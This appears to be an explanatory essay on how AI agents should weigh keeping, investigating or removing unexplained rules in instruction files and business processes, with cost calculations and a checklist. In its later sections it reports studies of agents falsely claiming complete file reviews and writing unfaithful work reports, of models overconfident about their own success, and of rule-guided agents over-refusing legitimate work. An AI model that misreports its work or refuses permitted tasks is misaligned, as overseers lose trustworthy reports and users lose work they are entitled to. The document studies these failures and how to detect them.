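If each update adds ten instructions, the file holds about 750 after 100 updates and about 7,500 after 1,000. If maintainers instead had a constant 3% chance of deleting each instruction at every update, an instruction would last about 33 updates on average, and the file would level off at about 330 instructions. Even a small constant chance of deletion eventually removes every instruction, because the chance that an instruction survives falls toward zero as updates accumulate.

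The file therefore keeps growing only if forgetting never levels off. If written notes always let somebody find the rationale at least one time in ten, the chance of deletion would never fall below 0.72%. The file in the example would then stop growing before it reached 1,400 instructions, provided instructions kept becoming unnecessary at the same rate. The calculation leaves out rewrites and doesn't show how many of the surviving instructions are useless.

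### Forgetting or usefulness?

Developers would also delete fewer old instructions if they had deleted the bad ones early, in which case survival would show usefulness. Chakrabarti tested a version of this argument in which some instructions are more fragile than others from the start. In his main analysis, forgetting explained about 81% of the variation in deletion rates between ages, while the fragility model predicted the rates worse than a simple average would. In a second analysis, which combined the projects differently, forgetting explained 66% and fragility 54%. Forgetting fits better in both analyses, but the second does not rule out some selection of useful instructions.

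Chakrabarti also found that developers deleted instructions they had written themselves 1.33 times as often as other developers did. Forgetting why instructions were written would produce this pattern, since authors remember their reasons best, but people may also feel freer to delete their own work.

An agent should treat an unexplained instruction's age as only weak evidence that the instruction is useful. It also shouldn't take age as a sign that the instruction is useless, because developers sometimes restore instructions that a rewrite had removed.

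### Testing whether written reasons help

To find out what causes the growth, Chakrabarti set up small artificial tasks using IFEval, a collection of writing instructions that a program can check, such as "use no commas". Each task hid two or three such requirements. One language model responded to a general request, and a program checked the response against some of the requirements and returned a vague complaint, such as that the word count was off. A second model, the maintainer, then added or deleted instructions for the next attempt, with no memory of earlier rounds.

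In some runs, the maintainer could attach a note to each instruction. The note recorded the failure that led to the instruction, a guess at the hidden requirement, what would prove the guess wrong, and which other guesses had already failed. Later maintainers could read these notes, but the writing model never saw them.

After 51 rounds on 184 tasks, maintainers without notes had 211.3% more instructions than the original task had needed, while maintainers with notes had 1.4% more. Both groups met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, so the notes made the instructions shorter but no more effective. Both groups had learned little, since the original instructions met 85.6% of the requirements.

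A shorter experiment, with 15 rounds on 64 tasks, separated the effect of reading a rationale from that of writing one.

| Notes available to the maintainer | Instructions beyond the smallest set that worked |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Maintainers wrote notes, but nobody read them | 35.9% |
| Unrelated notes from other tasks | −0.2% |
| Notes on the maintainer's own task | 12.7% |

Writing a reason seemed to help a little even if nobody read it, though that difference could be chance. Maintainers who were given unrelated notes shortened the instructions as much as those given genuine notes, but they met 5.1 percentage points fewer of the requirements, so they had probably deleted instructions that were needed. An agent that finds a wrong explanation beside a rule may delete the rule more readily than one that finds no explanation.

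Almost all of the benefit disappeared when maintainers wrote free-form notes instead of filling in the set fields. Chakrabarti chose those fields partly through an automated search, after several other formats had failed, so they may work less well for other tasks.

Another comparison varied the maintainer model and kept the writing model the same. The table compares the final number of instructions with the original number.

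| Maintainer | Extra instructions without notes | Extra instructions with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | −3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 207% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 572% | 221% |

The more capable models accumulated more instructions. Written reasons slowed the build-up and reduced the number of instructions by more for these models, but Opus 5 still ended with more than three times as many as the task had needed. This comparison used one run of 15 rounds.

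### A small test on real instruction files

Chakrabarti then took eleven real instruction files that developers had rewritten. A model read each project's history up to the rewrite and reconstructed a reason for every instruction. Another model pruned the old file with or without these reasons. A coding agent attempted 37 tasks from the projects under each version of the file, and two further models judged how well it followed the instructions the developers had kept.

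| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the developers' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by a model without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with reconstructed reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Chakrabarti emphasises that pruning with reasons scored 6.6 points higher than pruning without them. For an agent facing an unexplained rule, the comparison with the original file is more relevant. Leaving the file unchanged did better than pruning without reasons, which supports keeping a rule by default. Pruning with reasons did slightly better still, which shows that an agent can sometimes reconstruct useful reasons from old records.

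The evidence is thin, however. There were only eleven files, and deleting seven instructions out of 111 appeared to do as much damage as deleting 84, which is hard to believe. Some of these differences are probably noise.

All of this work is by one author, Chakrabarti, who says that his artificial tasks leave out instructions that matter only rarely. The payment delay is one such instruction. In the tasks, a maintainer that deleted a needed instruction could get a complaint within a few rounds, whereas a company that deleted the payment delay might not get one for two years. Chakrabarti warns that automated deletion based on recorded reasons will remove some instructions whose reasons were real. He advises keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting instructions that matter for safety.

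### Old habits in new code

Programmers complain that coding agents already default to keeping too much of what they don't understand. In *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, the blogger subjunct describes agents that add a fallback to support a feature the programmer wrote yesterday and is now trying to replace. The agents have no memory of why any of the code is there, so they treat all of it as necessary. Each new change has to work around the previous ones, and the program soon fills with restrictions that nobody needs.

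The post gives no figures, but its example is easy to recognise, and the agent could avoid the mistake with little effort. The version history shows who wrote the code and when, and if the author is the person giving the instructions, the agent can ask and get an answer in seconds. An agent that keeps yesterday's code because it doesn't know the code's purpose has skipped the earlier steps.

Unneeded instructions can also weaken the needed ones. The consultancy Thoughtworks warns in *Agent instruction bloat*, an entry in its guide to software practices, that models become more likely to ignore important instructions as instructions pile up. Sometimes an agent can't follow every instruction it has kept because some of them conflict. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) compared 386 pairs of matching sections from different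 instruction files in the same projects and found that 16.1% gave divergent guidance. In one project, the instruction in one file was to check code layout with a tool called Prettier, and in the other it was to use Biome.

Thoughtworks also reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user's request, with no measurable loss on its latest models. The entry doesn't describe the tests. The case offers little support for deleting unexplained rules, because Anthropic wrote the prompt and could presumably tell what most of it was for. Also, the tests could detect a loss only if they covered the failures the old instructions had prevented, and tests seldom cover rare failures. Thoughtworks recommends turning instructions into automatic checks where possible, and testing the rest against each new model to find those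 that model no longer needs.

### Writing the reason with the rule

Agents will need this default less often if organisations make fewer rules that nobody can explain. Anthropic says it tries to explain any rules it wants Claude to follow, partly because it expects rules that Claude understands to carry over to new situations better than unexplained ones.

Suppose that the company introduced the payment delay because of fraud and recorded the following eleven years ago:

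- **What happened:** an impostor changed a supplier's bank details and received a payment of $150,000.
- **How the rule helps:** the software notifies the supplier's existing contact, who has 24 hours to object.
- **Exception:** staff have confirmed the change by calling a number already on file.
- **No longer needed if:** the bank confirms that the new account belongs to the supplier.
- **Who decides:** the finance manager.

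An agent that read this note would see that the delay can't work as intended while the notice to suppliers is switched off. It would propose switching the notice back on, an idea it might have missed if it had asked only whether to keep or remove the delay. If the note took $10 of somebody's time, it would be well worth writing, since even an answer about the stationery rule is worth $300 a year. Notes about fraud controls may need restricted access, because a dishonest employee could also use them to learn what to avoid.

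In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) turned 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules in a similar format, each with its trigger, its exceptions, a safe alternative and a link to the evidence. They then tested Claude Code on 100 new tasks, each containing one step designed to cause trouble. With the rules, the share of runs in which the agent misbehaved fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share in which it completed the task rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. They compared having all of the rules with having none, so the results don't show how much the exceptions or the evidence contributed. The main drawback was that the agent now refused too much legitimate work, so even documented rules with exceptions can be too restrictive.

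### Expiry dates, reviews and a person who can say yes

An expiry date ends a rule unless somebody renews it, whereas a review date leaves the rule in force until somebody decides to end it. An expiry date suits the stationery rule because forgetting to renew it would do little damage. The payment delay should have a review date, because with an expiry date, a missed email could remove a fraud control.

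A simple calculation gives a sensible time between reviews. Suppose a review costs *R*, a useless rule wastes *c* a year, and a needed rule has a yearly chance *λ* of becoming useless. If it becomes useless between two reviews *T* years apart, it does so about halfway through on average, so

yearly cost ≈ R ÷ T + λ × c × T ÷ 2

This is lowest when T = √(2R ÷ λc). If a review costs $500 and each rule has a 10% yearly chance of becoming useless, the company should review the payment delay about every eight months and the second signature about every three years. Costly rules deserve frequent reviews even when they are probably needed. The formula assumes that the reviewer can tell whether a rule is still needed, which usually requires a record of the reason for it.

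A review can easily turn into another decision to keep the rule because nobody knows what it does. The agent should at least record where it looked and whom it asked, so that the next review doesn't repeat the same search. It should also report the cost of keeping the rule. A finance manager who has to approve another $20,000 a year for an unexplained delay has more reason to look for the reason behind it, or to accept a trial, than one who isn't told the cost.

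Somebody must also have the authority to retire the rule. Shanto and colleagues found that agent instruction files rarely cover ownership or maintenance, and that 40.4% of the files they analysed had only one recorded change. It is better to give the authority to a post than to a named employee, because employees leave. Whoever holds the post should be accountable for both the burden the rule imposes and the harm it may prevent.

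### When keeping the rule does harm

Keeping a rule by default is reasonable if the worst result is waste, but some rules harm people while everyone waits for an explanation. Suppose a supplier's old bank has closed its account, and the supplier can't pay wages until the company's next payment reaches its new account. The agent should tell the finance manager immediately and propose that this supplier be exempt from the delay once staff have confirmed the change by telephone. The delay should stay in force for everyone else.

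The same applies when a rule appears to break the law, discriminate against somebody or block help in an emergency. The agent still doesn't have the authority to delete the rule, but the harm is a reason to raise the problem and ask for a suspension at once, before it has finished searching for the rule's purpose. Anthropic goes further when life is at risk, saying that Claude should by default refer users to emergency services or give them basic safety information, whatever the company deploying it has told it.

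## Comparing the policies on cost and risk

Keeping an unexplained rule is one of five policies that an agent can compare in figures. The table below gives the expected gain from each in the first year, measured against keeping the rule. It assumes the following:

- A question costs $100. The rule owner knows the truth with probability 0.8 and otherwise admits to not knowing, in which case the agent keeps the rule.
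- Reading ten years of complete records costs $500.
- A trial suspends the rule in all cases for 30 days. The agent then removes the rule for good only if removal has a positive expected value.

| Policy | Payment rule | Chance of letting a fraud through | Stationery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| Remove it at once | −$2,500 | 11.8% | +$400 |
| Ask the owner | +$11,100 | 0% | +$460 |
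| Run a 30-day trial | −$205 | 1.2% | +$671 |
| Read ten years of records | +$13,390 | 0.08% | +$200 |

Keeping the rule is zero by definition, and the sums for removing it at once are the same as at the start. If the agent asks about the payment rule, it gains only when the owner knows the answer and the delay is useless:

(0.8 × 0.7 × $20,000) − $100 = **$11,100**

If it reads the records, it removes the delay when they show no stopped frauds. A needed delay would leave an empty ten-year log with probability 0.0067, and removing it would then lose a net $55,000 a year:

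(0.7 × $20,000) − (0.3 × 0.0067 × $55,000) − $500 ≈ **$13,390**

The stationery trial has two parts. During the first month, the company gains 30/365 of the $400 that it would expect from removing the rule for a year, or $33. A needed rule would produce a clean month with probability 0.016, so the remaining 335 days are worth

335/365 × [(0.7 × $1,000) − (0.3 × 0.016 × $1,000)] ≈ $638

and the total is **$671**. The payment trial only loses a month's share of $2,500, because the agent restores the delay whatever happens.

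No policy is best for both rules. A trial suits frequent, small harms, while checking records and asking questions suit rare, large ones. A trial's value depends more on how often the harm occurs than on its yearly total. Suppose the second signature prevented one $2,000 mistake a year instead of 50 mistakes of $40. The yearly harm would be the same, but a month without mistakes would be weak evidence that the signature was unnecessary, and the trial would be worth $422, hardly more than removing the rule at once. Checking records has a fixed cost, which is trivial beside a $20,000 saving but uses up half of a $1,000 one.

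The table overstates the trial's value because it leaves out the cost of arranging it. If the agent has to write to the owner for approval, the value of the stationery trial falls to $571. The agent would do better to use the same message to ask what the signature is for, and run the trial only if the owner doesn't know. This policy is worth (0.8 × $700) + (0.2 × $671) − $100 ≈ $594.

Combining policies also works well for the payment rule. If the agent asks the owner first and reads the ten-year log only when the owner doesn't know, the expected gain is about $13,780, slightly more than from reading the log straight away. After the usual quick search for the rule's date and author, the agent can wait for the owner's answer before starting the more expensive work of reading the log.

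### Where the ranking changes

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the best of the five policies.

| Assumption and starting value | Payment rule | Stationery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the rule is needed (0.3) | Remove at once below 0.01, read the records up to 0.82, ask up to 0.99, then keep | Run a trial up to 0.91, then keep |
| Chance that the owner knows (0.8) | Read the records up to 0.96, then ask | Run a trial at any value |
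| Cost of a question ($100) | Read the records at any cost | Run a trial at any cost |
| Loss from one failure ($150,000 or $40) | Remove at once below $43,000, read the records up to $2.4 million, then ask | Remove at once below $20, run a trial up to $185, then ask |

The better choice between removing the payment delay and keeping it changes at a probability of 0.27, but investigating is better than either at probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99. An agent that can investigate therefore needs only a rough estimate of the probability.

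The lower rankings are less stable. For the stationery rule, asking ranks below removing the rule at once if the probability is below 0.25, if the owner has less than a 71% chance of knowing, or if a question costs more than $160. The one-year limit also disadvantages policies with an upfront cost. Over two years, reading the stationery records is worth $900, compared with $800 for removing the rule at once.

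The value of the records policy depends most on how much evidence a needed rule would have left, which the table doesn't vary. In the earlier case of a delay that deters most fraudsters and leaves about one entry in ten years, reading the log is worth only about $7,430. Asking is the better choice there, as it is whenever the expected number of entries is below about 1.9. Reading the 90-day log in the example is worth nothing because it can't change the agent's decision.

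The same fall to $7,430 occurs when an agent reads two years of the log but believes it has read ten. This kind of mistake is common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, all small enough for the models to handle. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap in its report. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so the rates may be lower for a simple log.

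A search tool may return 20 documents without disclosing that it stopped at 20. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) found in experiments that agents overclaimed much less when tools disclosed what they had left out, except in claims about where documents came from. Before an agent treats a lack of log entries as evidence, it should search for an event it knows took place and check that the search finds it.

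Asking the owner has a similar weakness. Suppose the owner confidently gives a wrong answer in the 20% of cases where they don't know, instead of saying so. Asking about the payment rule is then worth $7,800 instead of $11,100, and the chance of letting a fraud through rises from zero to 2.4%.

### Two hundred rules and twenty questions

Suppose an agent has 200 unexplained rules, and the one person who might remember their origins can answer 20 questions. Forty of the rules are like the payment rule, but only 15 of those have complete ten-year logs. The other 160 are like the stationery rule. For 150 of these, people would notice a mistake within days, and the owners have already approved trials. Nobody would notice a mistake with the remaining ten.

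The agent should rank the rules by the value of information, which depends on what it could do without asking. For a payment-type rule with no old log, it would otherwise keep the rule, so asking adds $11,100. For one with a complete log, asking adds only about $390, because the agent could probably find the answer in the log. Asking before an approved stationery trial loses $77.

| Rules | What the agent does | Expected gain in the first year |
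|---|---|---|
| 20 of the 25 payment-type rules without old logs | Asks | $222,000 |
| The other five | Keeps them | $0 |
| 15 payment-type rules with complete logs | Reads the logs | $200,800 |
| 150 stationery-type rules with visible mistakes | Runs trials | $100,600 |
| Ten stationery-type rules with hidden mistakes | Keeps them | $0 |

The total is about $523,000. If the agent had ranked the rules by stakes alone and picked 20 of the 40 payment-type rules at random, its questions would have added about $142,000 instead of $222,000. It would have asked about several rules that it could have explained from the logs.

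About four of the 20 questions will go unanswered, so the agent keeps roughly 19 rules without learning what they are for. On paper, it could gain another $4,000 by removing the ten rules that nobody would notice it had wrongly removed. But the agent assumes such mistakes are small partly because nobody has reported a large one, and people can't report mistakes they don't notice.

The trials should run in six monthly batches of 25. If all 150 rules are removed in the same month and a wrong order gets through, it will be hard to tell which rule would have stopped it. Batches make the results easier to interpret, but reduce the first year's gain by about $21,000.

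The ranking also has to change as answers arrive. In the procedure that Dong and colleagues propose, the agent recalculates the value of each possible question after every reply. One reply may settle several rules, and *Receiver-Conditioned Clarification for Multi-Agent Food Assistance* (2026) describes a way to count this. The controller simulates each possible reply, updates the shared fact once, and then recalculates every decision that depends on it. If five of the payment-type rules without logs came from the same fraud, and one question could explain them all, the 20 questions would cover 24 rules and add about $267,000. Recalculating the decisions together also avoids counting a benefit twice, as could happen when two delays run at the same time and dropping one saves nothing until the other is dropped too.

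Agents perform worse when the number of questions they can ask is limited. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on customer-service tasks in which a simulated user revealed preferences only when asked. With a limit of three questions per task, agents kept 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions, but they earned much of that reward without asking anything. They kept 80% of the reward that asking had added with a limit of three questions, and 49% with a limit of one.

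In the same study, three GPT models chose questions by estimating how much each would tell them about the user's needs. Another model judged these questions less valuable than those the three models asked under the same limit without estimating, and the agents earned 4.6 fewer points out of 100 for the same demand on the user's attention. An agent that ranks rules should therefore show its estimates of the saving, the possible harm and the expected number of failures for each rule, so that a person can correct them.

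### Losses that the firm or its suppliers could not bear

All these figures are averages, and an average can be positive when the risk is intolerable. For example, if a small firm has $150,000 in reserve and its agent puts the probability that the payment delay is needed at 0.25, removing the delay looks slightly profitable. But removal also brings a 9.8% chance of at least one fraud in the first year, which would use up the whole reserve. If the firm then closes, it can't collect the savings that were supposed to make up for the loss.

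AI training usually aims to maximise the average reward over infinitely many runs. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that this average can be very different from what happens over time in a single run, and a firm gets only one run. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) shows that optimal planning can lead a planner to weigh losses more heavily than gains when it could be ruined, so a small firm's caution need not be an error of judgement.

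Before comparing the policies' averages, the agent should ask its principal how large a loss the firm could bear and what chance of such a loss it would accept, then rule out any policy that exceeds these limits. A firm that accepted a one-in-1,000 chance could let the agent read the records and remove the delay if they were empty, but not run the trial. As with trials, the limit applies to the combined risk across rules, which is already about 1.2% for the 15 payment-type rules with complete logs.

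Expected value also depends on whose losses the agent counts. If suppliers bear half of each fraud loss, the company's expected gain from removing the payment delay is $20,000 − (0.3 × $37,500) = $8,750 a year, so an agent that served only its principal's budget would remove it. But suppliers would lose an average of $11,250 a year, leaving a combined expected loss of $2,500 a year.

Anthropic wants Claude to consider the interests of third parties as well as those of its principals. Anthropic also says Claude should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked. An agent proposing a rule change should state the total harm first and then who would bear each part. Otherwise, a finance manager who sees only the company's share may approve a change that mostly moves the loss to somebody else.

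### The same mistake in many places

Suppose agents running on the same model remove the payment delay at 100 companies. If each company's need for the delay is independent of the others', about 30 need it, and the companies together lose around $250,000 a year. But the delay may be needed at all of the companies or at none of them, for instance because they are all exposed to the same criminal group. Then there is a 70% chance that the companies together gain $2 million and a 30% chance that they lose $5.5 million. The average is the same, but gains at some companies no longer offset losses at others.

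A second opinion from another model may not help much. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models predicted whether agents built on them would complete 100 software tasks. Before work began, all three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Developers have since replaced these models, but more capable models aren't necessarily more independent. In the market experiments of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company.

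An organisation that runs many copies of an agent can reduce this risk by letting a few copies try each kind of change first, then waiting long enough for harm to appear before the rest follow. The wait might be two months for stationery rules. It would be years for payment delays, so a person responsible for all the affected sites should decide whether agents may remove those delays at all.

### Probabilities the agent has misjudged

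Agents also tend to be too confident in their own work. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review finished software repairs, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted an average success rate of 73% (actual rate 35%), Gemini 3 Pro 77% (actual 22%) and Claude Opus 4.5 61% (actual 27%). The estimates improved when the models were told to look for bugs before judging a repair. For GPT, this simply lowered every estimate, while the other two models appeared to become somewhat better at telling good repairs from bad ones. By analogy, an agent should look for ways that removing a rule could cause harm before it estimates whether removal is safe.

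Training may help further. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training on the actual outcomes of tasks can make a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of success or failure. But this training needs examples of outcomes, and there are usually few for rare harms.

An agent that acts on its most attractive estimates will promise too much, even if its estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The optimizer's curse* that the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, turn out worse than estimated, because a high estimate is more likely to contain a favourable error. Suppose removing any of 200 rules would save nothing, but the agent's estimates are typically off by $1,000 in either direction. About 100 removals will look profitable, by an average of $800, so the agent will report about $80,000 in savings that don't exist.

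The remedy is to pull each estimate toward what is normal for rules of that kind:

adjusted estimate = normal value + w × (estimate − normal value)

Here, *w* is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If true values typically differ from zero by $500 and the errors are typically $1,000, *w* is 0.2, and an estimated gain of $400 becomes $80. An agent rarely knows these two variances, but it can learn them by comparing its earlier estimates with what the removals saved.

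### A checklist for an unexplained rule

1. If the rule is hurting somebody now, tell the owner at once and propose an exception.
2. Search the records close at hand for the rule's date, its author and what happened just before. Check how far back the logs go.
3. Write down the yearly saving, the worst harm you can describe, how often it would happen and who would bear it. Rule out any change that risks a loss those people couldn't bear.
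4. Ask the owner what the rule is for and whether you may change it, starting with the rules where an answer adds most.
5. If the owner doesn't know, read the full records, provided that a needed rule would have left several entries.
6. If doubt remains, propose a trial, provided that the harm is small and reparable and a needed rule would probably fail about three times before the trial ends.
7. Otherwise keep the rule, report what it costs and set a date for a review.
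8. Record the reason, the decision and the cases it covers beside the rule.

If the agent can ask only a few questions, it should do the fifth step before the fourth for rules with good logs. It needs the owner's permission for any change, whichever step produced the evidence. For the last step, *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) suggests storing each approved lesson with a version and a stated scope, so that later agents reuse it only while that scope still applies.

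### Signs that an agent went through the motions

An agent can complete every step on a checklist and still fail to correct the decisive error. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), all eight research agents that had to pass set checks recalculated their main results, compared with one of eight agents without checks. Yet fifteen of the sixteen named the same excluded entry, because the checks didn't cover the stage where the decisive error arose. The experiment was too small to show whether checks improve conclusions.

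The agent's own account is weak evidence of what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Often the agent had done real work, but the work didn't support its conclusion. One agent tested a repaired program with a stand-in for the service the program had to connect to. The agent reported that the program should start normally, but the program froze as soon as the user tried it.

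Some warning signs in a report show a reviewer where to look in the log of the agent's actions.

| Warning sign in the report | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| The stated purpose would fit almost any rule | Whether the agent quotes a record that existed before it began |
| The agent claims to have searched all the records | Which files it opened, and whether the search stopped at a limit |
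| The owner "was consulted" | Whether the question reached someone who could know, and whether the reply came before the change |
| A clean trial is the only evidence for removal | How many failures a needed rule would have produced in that time |
| The agent says the rule can be restored | Whether it restored the rule and ran a case through it, or only saved a copy |
| Every rule has the same estimated probability | Whether any finding changed an estimate or a decision |

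Specific checks like these probably work better than a general request to look for problems. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records of the work behind them. When they only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. A detector they built with the same model and a list of common kinds of error caught 87% and raised fewer false alarms.

A reviewer can also look across the whole batch for signs that an agent made up explanations. In the example with 200 rules, an honest agent would leave about 19 unexplained. If an agent reports a purpose for all 200, the reviewer should pick ten at random and ask for the record behind each.
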